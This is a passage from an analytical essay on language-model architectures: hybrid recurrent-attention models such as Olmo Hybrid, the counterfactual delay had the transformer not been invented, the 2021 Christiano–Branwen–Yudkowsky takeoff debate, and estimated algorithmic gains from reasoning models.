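A hybrid model uses recurrent layers for efficient processing and attention layers for exact recall. Olmo Hybrid is the most careful large test of this idea. It is based on Olmo 3, an earlier transformer from the same developers. In Olmo 3, one layer in four has full attention and the other three attend only to the last 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces those three with gated DeltaNet layers and keeps most of the training setup the same.

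Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer training tokens, and matched its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 49 percent fewer. Both models use about the same compute per token, so Olmo 3 needed about 1.5 times as much compute to reach the same loss and about twice as much to reach the same MMLU score. After the main stage of training, Olmo Hybrid was better at mathematics but worse at code. After a further stage on selected data, it led in every group of the main test suite, but was slightly behind on two of the four tests that the developers had held back.

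The hybrid did better with long texts. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in a long prompt, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3 when both used the same method to handle longer prompts. At 4,000 tokens it scored three points lower than Olmo 3. Both models had full attention in a quarter of their layers, so the test compares recurrence with short-range attention in the remaining layers. It doesn't show that a hybrid would beat a transformer with full attention throughout.

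Merrill and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to smaller models of three kinds. In the Chinchilla form of the law, which they used, the part of the loss that depends on the number of training tokens D is B / D^β. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable, so they fixed β at 0.22 for all three kinds and compared the constants. B was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To bring this part of the loss to the same level, the transformer needs

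`(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8`

times as many tokens. A gain of this kind is worth having, but it is far smaller than the estimated gain from replacing the LSTM. It is also uncertain at large budgets. For 10^22 FLOP, the fits predict a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

Merrill and colleagues suspect that hybrids learn faster because they can perform more kinds of computation. Assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, they proved that a hybrid can solve a task that neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can solve alone. The task is to follow a series of swaps among five pointers and then look up the item that one of them points to. But versions without the doubled β, which did badly at following swaps, scaled about as well on ordinary text. The researchers acknowledge that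 this conflicts with their explanation.

The best share of attention seems to be fairly small. Among models with 600 million to a billion parameters, one attention layer in four did better than one in two or one in eight. Spreading the attention layers through the stack worked better than putting nearly all of them in the middle. Removing attention completely is riskier. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that when a model must apply a series of functions, each to the result of the one before, even exponentially many linear-attention layers add little to what a few full-attention layers can do.

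### What developers were using in late 2026

Tan and colleagues at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, inventoried 59 releases up to 22 September 2026. They count no hybrids among the releases from 2022 and 2023, 9 among the 25 from 2024 and 2025, and 17 among the 27 from 2026. However, their definition includes models that only mix full attention with short-range or other restricted attention. If hybrids must contain recurrent or linear-attention layers, the counts fall to 6 of 25 and 9 of 27. Six of the nine from 2026 are versions of Qwen, so the move toward recurrence depends heavily on one developer.

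| Model | Release | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Share with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Lightning Attention | Full | 1 in 8 |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | Full | 1 in 4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | Full, with compressed keys and values | 1 in 4 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August 2026 | Gated DeltaNet | Full | 1 in 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August 2026 | Kimi Delta Attention | Sparse | 11 of 45 |

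Lightning Attention is a form of linear attention, and Kimi Delta Attention is a gated DeltaNet with finer control over how its memory fades. In sparse attention, the network selects some of the earlier tokens and compares the query only with those.

These models are large, with 2.8 trillion parameters in Kimi K3 and 2.4 trillion in the largest Qwen3.8. Tan and colleagues also looked at eleven of the highest-scoring open-weight models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Five of them have recurrent layers, and all eleven keep some form of attention. By contrast, the Mamba and RWKV models, which have no attention, have stayed below 15 billion parameters, according to *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026).

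Developers mostly advertise savings in memory and time. Moonshot AI reported in *Kimi Linear* (2025) that, in its own tests, a hybrid with attention in a quarter of its layers did better than a full-attention model trained the same way. The hybrid needed up to 75 percent less memory for keys and values, because three-quarters of its layers don't store them, and it generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Nvidia also tested its own Nemotron-H models (2025) and said they ran up to three times as fast as transformers of similar size, with equal or better accuracy.

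MiniMax, by contrast, used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of MiniMax-01 and M1, then returned to full attention for M2. In a post about M2, its researchers said that the earlier hybrid had appeared to match full attention on common tests, but was clearly weaker at multi-step reasoning when trained at a larger scale. They also found the software for running linear attention less mature. M3 then combined 3 layers of full attention with 57 of sparse attention, so the company still wanted to reduce the computation attention requires, but didn't go back to recurrence. The MiniCPM models made a similar switch in 2026, from a hybrid in February to a family of small models with full attention in September.

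DeepSeek's releases in the inventory have no recurrent layers. The company has cut costs by compressing keys and values and by making attention sparse. K2-Horizon, another of the eleven high-scoring models, uses full attention in every layer. So developers with similar goals and access to the same published research have chosen different designs, and their models are too close in quality for architecture to be the main thing separating them. The scores also reflect size, data and post-training, as Tan and colleagues warn.

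None of this, including the inventory, covers GPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly don't disclose the architectures of their flagship models, which may be ordinary transformers, hybrids or something unpublished.

### How much the rivals owe to the transformer

The recurrent models are strong evidence that self-attention isn't the only way to lower a language model's loss. xLSTM does it without attention, relying mainly on gates and a matrix of stored key-value pairs, both of which researchers already had in the 1990s. The 2017 transformer design doesn't look optimal either. If Olmo Hybrid's results hold at larger sizes, a transformer performs better and needs less compute when most of its attention layers are replaced.

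But these models still borrow from the transformer's design. xLSTM 7B alternates recurrent layers with feed-forward units, as a transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward units. In Olmo Hybrid, each recurrent head takes its queries, keys and values from the same kind of learned matrices as an attention head, and sends its output to the same place. This is why Olmo Hybrid's developers could swap one kind of head for the other inside an existing model. They could also reuse the data, settings and tests developed for transformers over several years.

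Some researchers go beyond borrowing the transformer's layout and convert a trained transformer into another kind of model. Tan and colleagues describe a method that first trains a version with only linear attention to imitate the original. It then restores full attention one layer at a time, choosing the layers where this brings the copy closest to the original. The finished hybrid uses much less full attention, but a transformer had to be trained first.

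How much the rivals count against the transformer therefore depends on which part of it is considered the insight. If it was self-attention, the case for a deep insight has weakened since 2017, because other operations can replace most of it and sometimes improve the result. If it was the stack, in which layers that exchange information between positions alternate with feed-forward layers and process the whole text at once during training, most of the rivals have copied it. But that design wasn't entirely new, since convolutional translation models such as ConvS2S had already combined parallel training with a deep stack.

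No one has yet tested the stronger claim, that attention itself is dispensable, at the largest scale. Every high-scoring open model in Tan and colleagues' comparison can access individual earlier tokens, and MiniMax noticed its hybrid's weakness only after scaling up. A purely recurrent model of Kimi K3's size would be a much better test than another comparison at 7 billion parameters, but a developer would have to risk a very expensive training run.

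## What would have happened without the transformer, and what that says about AI progress

How much the transformer changed history depends on how soon another group would have found something as good, as well as on how far it beat the LSTM. The eight inventors saved the field a year or so if another group was close, but otherwise language models might have stalled for much longer. Paul Christiano and Gwern Branwen argued about this online in 2021. The answer also affects forecasts, because Yudkowsky expects more improvements as large as the transformer, while Christiano expects improvements to get smaller.

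### The 2021 exchange

The argument began when Christiano told Yudkowsky, in a discussion between them, that he wouldn't count the switch from LSTMs to transformers as the kind of leap Yudkowsky predicted, because the gain wasn't that big. He said he would be surprised if an innovation made the difference between a method that scaled and one that didn't.

Branwen thought progress would have stalled without the transformer. He said LSTMs with more than 100 million parameters hardly existed because they gained little from growing past that size, and he cited the LSTM curves of Kaplan and colleagues. He doubted that anyone could train a recurrent network as large as GPT-3. In his version of history without the transformer, OpenAI spends $10 million on a recurrent GPT-3, sees that it fails, and stops. Other companies have no success to copy, so the field settles for small recurrent networks.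 He compared this to aerospace, which never produced the personal rocket planes that people forecast in the 1950s. "We can observe the counterfactual by simply looking," he wrote, since no better recurrent network had appeared to keep progress going.

Christiano replied that nobody can observe what would have happened without the transformer, because it depends on what other researchers would have done and how well it would have worked. Attention was already popular in LSTMs by 2017, so he asked whether Branwen meant a history in which attention never caught on, or one in which people used it for translation but nobody thought of self-attention. He accepted that Branwen might be right about some of these histories, but he had little interest in the ones he found implausible. In the discussion with Yudkowsky, he had summed up the transformer's history as researchers removing the LSTM from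 the LSTM with attention.

Christiano is right that looking at what happened after 2017 isn't enough. Researchers then had a better design and much less reason to improve LSTMs, so the lack of better LSTMs is weak evidence that nobody could have built them. But people had worked on recurrent networks for many years before 2017, with plenty of incentive, and hadn't found anything as good as the transformer.

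Branwen also said that the designers of the attention-free networks appearing in 2021 started from a modern transformer and asked how much of it they could remove. That is a fair description of much later work too. The best evidence of what would have happened without the transformer is therefore what people were doing with recurrent networks before they had absorbed the transformer, rather than today's rivals to it.

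### Large recurrent networks before the transformer

Five months before the transformer paper, researchers at Google had already built LSTM language models with up to 137 billion parameters (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017, *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*). Between two LSTM layers, they put a mixture of experts, made up of as many as several thousand small feed-forward networks. For each word, a gating network scored all the experts, kept the best few (four in most of the language models), and averaged their outputs. Because the model skipped the other experts for that word, it could have a huge number of parameters without a matching increase in computation.

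They tested smaller versions on about 829 million words of news text. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The parameter counts exclude the tables of vectors that represent words.

| Model | Parameters | Multiplications per word | Perplexity after 10 passes | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier LSTM | 151 million | 151 million | 34.7 | 59 hours, 32 GPUs |
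| LSTM with experts, low budget | 4.3 billion | 9 million | 34.1 | 15 hours, 16 GPUs |
| LSTM with experts, high budget | 4.4 billion | 143 million | 28.0 | 47 hours, 32 GPUs |

Shazeer and colleagues also reported how many operations per second each GPU achieved. Multiplying that by the number of GPUs and the training time gives about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP for the earlier LSTM and 6.4 × 10^17 for the low-budget model, which did slightly better. The low-budget model thus used nearly twelve times less compute and was still recurrent. The earlier LSTM came from another paper, so some of the reduction may come from better training. For transformers, Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of only a twofold reduction from mixture of experts. But a twelvefold reduction is in the same range as the transformer's measured gain over the LSTM in small experiments.

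These results contradict Branwen's claim as he stated it. The earlier LSTMs in the comparison ranged from 2 million to 151 million parameters, and their quality improved greatly with size. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky had guessed that the older networks would fail outright or level off at the scale of OpenAI's first GPT, about 117 million parameters, but they evidently didn't.

Branwen's underlying point holds up better. Recurrence was already getting in the way of scaling, and the people who wanted to scale knew it. Most of the 4.4 billion parameters were in the experts, and the recurrent layers stayed fairly small. Shazeer and colleagues suspected that putting experts inside the LSTM's own matrices would work even better, but they noted a serious obstacle. Experts between the layers could process all the words of a passage as one large batch, whereas with experts inside the recurrent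 loop, the model would have to compute each word's result before starting on the next.

"Outrageously Large Neural Networks", a 2017 paper about LSTMs, set the goal of training a trillion-parameter model on a trillion words and said this should be possible by adding hardware. Google passed a trillion parameters in 2021 with the Switch Transformer, one of the systems that Branwen said would not exist without the transformer. The Switch Transformer's main idea, and the ambition behind it, came from the LSTM paper. Noam Shazeer worked on both papers and, between them, on the original transformer.

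### Pretraining with LSTMs

The other half of the GPT recipe is pretraining, in which a network learns to predict ordinary text and then applies what it has learned to other tasks. This also predates the transformer. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, which OpenAI published in April 2017, two months before the transformer paper, describes an LSTM variant with 4,096 units, trained to predict the next byte of a review. One unit came to track whether the review was favourable, though nobody had trained it to. With a simple threshold, this unit alone classified film reviews with 92.3 percent accuracy. All 4,096 units together reached 92.9 percent, compared with 94.1 percent for the best system at the time. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le had reached 92.8 percent in 2015, also by first training an LSTM on unlabelled text.

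ULMFiT and ELMo, two widely noticed systems of early 2018, came out after the transformer paper but still used LSTMs. They pretrained them on general text and improved results on a range of language tasks. The first GPT followed in June 2018 and did much the same with a transformer. OpenAI also tried an LSTM in its place and got a lower average score, but the LSTM had one layer and the transformer had twelve, so the comparison doesn't show how well a deeper LSTM would have done.

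Someone could also have used LSTMs to argue for bigger budgets. In December 2017, Joel Hestness and colleagues published power-law scaling curves for recurrent language models without citing the transformer, about two years before the OpenAI paper that made such curves famous. Those curves could have given investors evidence that more compute would bring steady improvement, although each increase in compute might have helped less than it did with transformers.

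A later experiment gives some idea of what LSTMs could do with attention. *Language Modeling on One GPU* describes a network by Stephen Merity that combined an LSTM with a single attention head and a slimmed-down feed-forward unit. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, it needed 1.068 bits per character, compared with 0.99 for a transformer with twice as many parameters. Merity had the transformer to learn from, so this isn't a clean test of how LSTMs would have developed without it. Still, his network came within 8 percent of a well-funded model after most of the field had abandoned LSTMs.

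A complete stall therefore looks unlikely. Before the transformer or without using it, researchers had developed attention, pretraining and very large models, and they strongly wanted to build larger ones. The plain LSTM might well have stopped being worth the money at some point, as Branwen believed, but people were already adding to it. In early 2017 researchers still lacked a way to keep all this without having to process words one after another, and several groups were looking for one.

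### From multipliers to years

The compute multipliers from earlier experiments can be turned into a rough delay. If an LSTM needs M times as much compute as a transformer, and budgets grow by a factor of g each year, people using LSTMs reach the same loss later by

`delay in years = ln(M) / ln(g)`

Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1 times a year for notable models, so a multiplier of 10 corresponds to a delay of ln 10 / ln 4.1, or about 1.6 years. The last column of the table shows the delay if spending had stopped growing and only the hardware had improved. For the hardware, they take Moore's law, the historical rate at which chips improve, to give a factor of 32 over ten years, or 1.41 a year.

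| Multiplier | Basis | Delay with budgets growing 4.1-fold a year | Delay with better hardware only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Well-trained recurrent translator, by GPU time | 0.5 years | 2 years |
| 7.2 | Published language models, 2012–2023 | 1.4 years | 6 years |
| 10 | Round figure | 1.6 years | 7 years |
| 77 | Small LSTM experiments extended to 2017 budgets | 3.1 years | 13 years |
| 352 | The same experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 4.2 years | 17 years |

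Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the multiplier, going from 10 to 352 adds only two and a half years as long as budgets keep growing. Whether budgets would have kept growing matters more, and Branwen's argument is strongest on this point. He didn't think investors would pay for larger and larger networks that improved slowly. If he was right, even a multiplier of 10 means a delay of most of a decade.

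I don't think the evidence supports such a complete loss of interest.

 

Compute for notable AI models was growing quickly before 2017, and image recognition, speech and game-playing gave companies other reasons to buy hardware. Google's plan for a trillion parameters also predates the transformer. But spending on language models might plausibly have slowed somewhat without it, so if nobody had found a substitute, the true delay would probably have fallen between the two columns.

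Branwen extended Amazon's speech curves to GPT-3's budget, starting the two designs level, and got an advantage of 6.4 times for the transformer. At the usual growth in budgets, that is a delay of only 1.3 years. He called it a lower bound because the speech networks were already close to their minimum loss, whereas GPT-3 was still far from its own.

The figure of 352 may also be too low, because it applies the Chinchilla correction to the LSTM but not to the transformer. With good training recipes for both models, the extrapolated multiplier for 2023 is about 1,300, which means a delay of 5.1 years.

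Other improvements would have shortened the wait. Better training text, for example, presumably helps an LSTM too. If such improvements made training 1.5 times as efficient each year on top of the growth in budgets, the delays for factors of 10, 77 and 352 would drop to 1.3, 2.4 and 3.2 years. These delays are in the same range as the nearly two years of progress that Ho and colleagues credit to the transformer.

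All of these figures assume that nobody finds a substitute, which is their least believable assumption. By mid-2017 Google researchers had built a sentence-matching model on attention alone, and Facebook's convolutional translator trained in parallel and used attention in every decoder layer. If someone had combined these ideas by 2019, the delay would have been about two years, regardless of the LSTM's multiplier. AI would also have made up much of the lost progress quickly, because hardware would have kept improving and the new design could have used it at once. Branwen called this unused capacity a compute overhang. A late transformer would therefore have made progress look more sudden, even if it changed the level of AI in 2026 only modestly.

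A delay of one to three years seems the most reasonable estimate. That is long enough to matter a great deal to the companies involved, but much shorter than the stall Branwen described.

### What the transformer implies about takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability. By the definition used in the 2021 discussion, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was likely but put about 30 percent on a fast one, so he and Yudkowsky differed in degree.

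Christiano agreed that a new architecture would cause a fast takeoff under certain conditions. Suppose the known methods stop improving at 10^25 FLOP while researchers have budgets of 10^30, and a new method is more than ten times as efficient. Its inventors could use 100,000 times more compute than anyone before them. He didn't think the transformer was an example. He also thought such gaps would get rarer, because researchers in a mature field work close to the largest scale their budgets allow and fix problems as they appear.

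The early growth of the GPT models partly fits his description. GPT-3 used more than ten thousand times as much training compute as the large translation transformer of 2017. But this growth took three years and several generations of models, and it was possible because the first models were so cheap. Christiano pointed out that spending a hundred times more is easy when that means a million dollars, but that at ten billion it will happen only for the most important tasks.

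Yudkowsky expected techniques to saturate, so that further progress would need new ones. He thought there were many more ideas like the transformer to find, and he guessed that artificial general intelligence would take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. But when Christiano asked whether the transformer was a big insight, Yudkowsky said it was hard to say. His own example of a big insight was learning how to train deep networks without the signals inside them growing too large or fading away. Christiano answered that this, too, had accumulated from small insights in different places, such as residual connections and batch normalization.

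Christiano based his expectation of smaller leaps on the number of people involved. A team can make a giant improvement if its effort is large compared with all previous work on the problem. A small team can also make one by luck, but this becomes less likely as more people try. He regarded the transformer as a win by a small group. He said that within a few years, even a fourfold gain from a single innovation would greatly surprise him.

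Carl Shulman, a researcher who took part in the discussion, argued from the same history that thousands of people contribute to computer science and that a single idea has rarely transformed performance without weaker predecessors. He expected AI to speed up its own development, possibly by a great deal, but said that assuming a huge algorithmic leap at the same moment would add a "separate, additional miracle". The transformer is consistent with this view because it had weaker predecessors, including recurrent translation models with attention.

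Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, didn't see two miracles. He replied that if general reasoning arrives as one ability, the ability to do AI research comes with it. He also questioned what we can learn from past inventions about whether an efficient algorithm for human-level science exists, since that is a fact about algorithms. The transformer therefore can't settle the argument. It is evidence about how often large improvements occur in a busy field, but only weak evidence about whether a much better method remains to be found.

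### Model recipes and data since 2019

Progress since 2021 is a better test of who was right about the size of later gains. In 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who often covers AI, and J. Han compared improvements in model recipes with improvements in training text. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe, from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and one public text collection. They trained models on the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

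At the largest budget, six years of better recipes reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, or about 1.24 a year, and six years of better text reduced it by a factor of 12, or about 1.51 a year. Together they reduced it by a factor of 1.57 a year, or roughly 15 over the six years. This is far less than 3.7 × 12 = 44, so the savings overlap, though Patel and Han found that the effects on test scores were mostly additive.

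This is good but limited evidence for Christiano. He said a fourfold gain from a single change would surprise him, and six years of public changes to the transformer recipe together produced less than that. The experiment also gives Hanson some support. He thought that minds were mostly content, and here better text helped more than better structure. The text improved because of larger web scrapes and careful extraction and filtering, including classifiers trained to pick out useful pages.

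The experiment has limits, though. Nobody can tune every setting, so some recipes do worse than they should, and the 2022 recipe and one text collection did worse than their predecessors at the largest budget.

 

Patel and Han also think the main contribution of recipe changes was to make much larger training runs possible, which compute savings don't measure. Mixture of experts, sparse attention and more stable training matter most in runs far above 10^19 FLOP. Clean text may matter less for large models, which have room to absorb poor material. The relative contributions of recipes and text could therefore be quite different in the largest runs. The experiment also can't show how much the switch from LSTMs helped, because the first recipe was already a transformer.

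### Reasoning models as the next large gain

The best candidate for a later leap was a change in training that left the architecture largely alone. In late 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which it had trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. In August 2025 Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the gain as an equivalent increase in training compute. Anson Ho and Arden Berg fitted a curve relating training compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models. They used it to estimate that GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed about nine times more compute to match o1 on a set of difficult science questions. Across several models and tests, their central estimate was a tenfold gain, with a range from 1 to 100, and they thought it plausible that this was larger than the transformer's gain on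 those tests.

Taken at face value, this is the kind of win that Yudkowsky expected and Christiano didn't. But reasoning saves training compute partly by using more compute every time the model runs, which the transformer didn't do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 10 to 20 times as many tokens with extended thinking on as with it off. The alternative would have been a model trained with ten times more compute. Under the Chinchilla rule, such a model has about 3.2 times as many parameters and uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token. For an answer of ordinary length, it would use several times less compute than the reasoning model.

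Epoch AI also tried to separate the effect of the training from that of the longer answers, and found that they contributed about equally. If the two effects multiply to give a factor of 10, each contributes √10, or about 3.2, so the training alone would fall just short of Christiano's threshold of four. Even 3.2 overstates the effect of the training, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor even with extended thinking switched off. The gains also varied, from essentially none on about a tenth of the benchmarks to large ones in mathematics.

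Christiano had predicted that in a disagreement like this, Yudkowsky would point to a new ability that nobody had been measuring, and he himself would reply that nobody had tried hard to improve it before. Reasoning models fit that pattern fairly well. On his theory, large gains should appear where few people have worked, and few labs had put much money into this kind of training before o1. The estimate is too uncertain to give either man a clear win.

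Outsiders may also be missing the largest gains. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that every leading company regularly finds compute multipliers. He said that multipliers of about 1.2 are frequent and that one of about 10 comes along "every once in a while." If so, leaps as large as the transformer's first measured gains still happen, and companies keep them secret. But he gave no examples in that remark, and small gains can also produce a large total, since thirteen gains of 1.2 multiply to more than 10 if they don't overlap.

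### Who could find the next one

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the transformer would have looked unimpressive in a very small test, because its advantage seems to grow with compute. Another such idea might even do worse than existing methods at first, and a team with little hardware could discard it. Since recognizing an insight may take a lot of compute, a small group is less likely to pull ahead of everybody through insight alone. Restrictions on compute could also slow the discovery of new methods, in addition to their use.

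They also describe progress as long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture, and suggest that future gains may depend on finding new architectures. This goes further than their evidence allows, because they left better data out of their total. Patel and Han found that data contributed more than recipes over the following period. An analysis that counts mainly changes to the model will tend to find that the largest change dominates.

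One AI safety researcher argued in 2025 that a design closer to the brain's cortex could reach human-level ability with a thousandth of the training compute that language models used in 2022. He cited the separate curves for LSTMs and transformers as proof that different designs can get very different results from the same compute. They can, but the transformer is a poor precedent for a thousandfold gain, because the measured differences at small scale are less than 30-fold and multipliers in the hundreds rest on extrapolation. RWKV, Mamba and xLSTM have also ended up close to the transformer rather than far ahead of it. This could mean that most gains now come from scale, or equally that all these designs share a limit that a different kind of learning wouldn't have.

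A history of small steps also doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that many of the improvements in training text seem like ones an automated researcher could find by trial and error. It would filter the text in a new way, train a small model, check the score and repeat. If AI systems can do that work faster than people, progress could accelerate sharply without another invention like the transformer. Shulman thought this was the most likely route.
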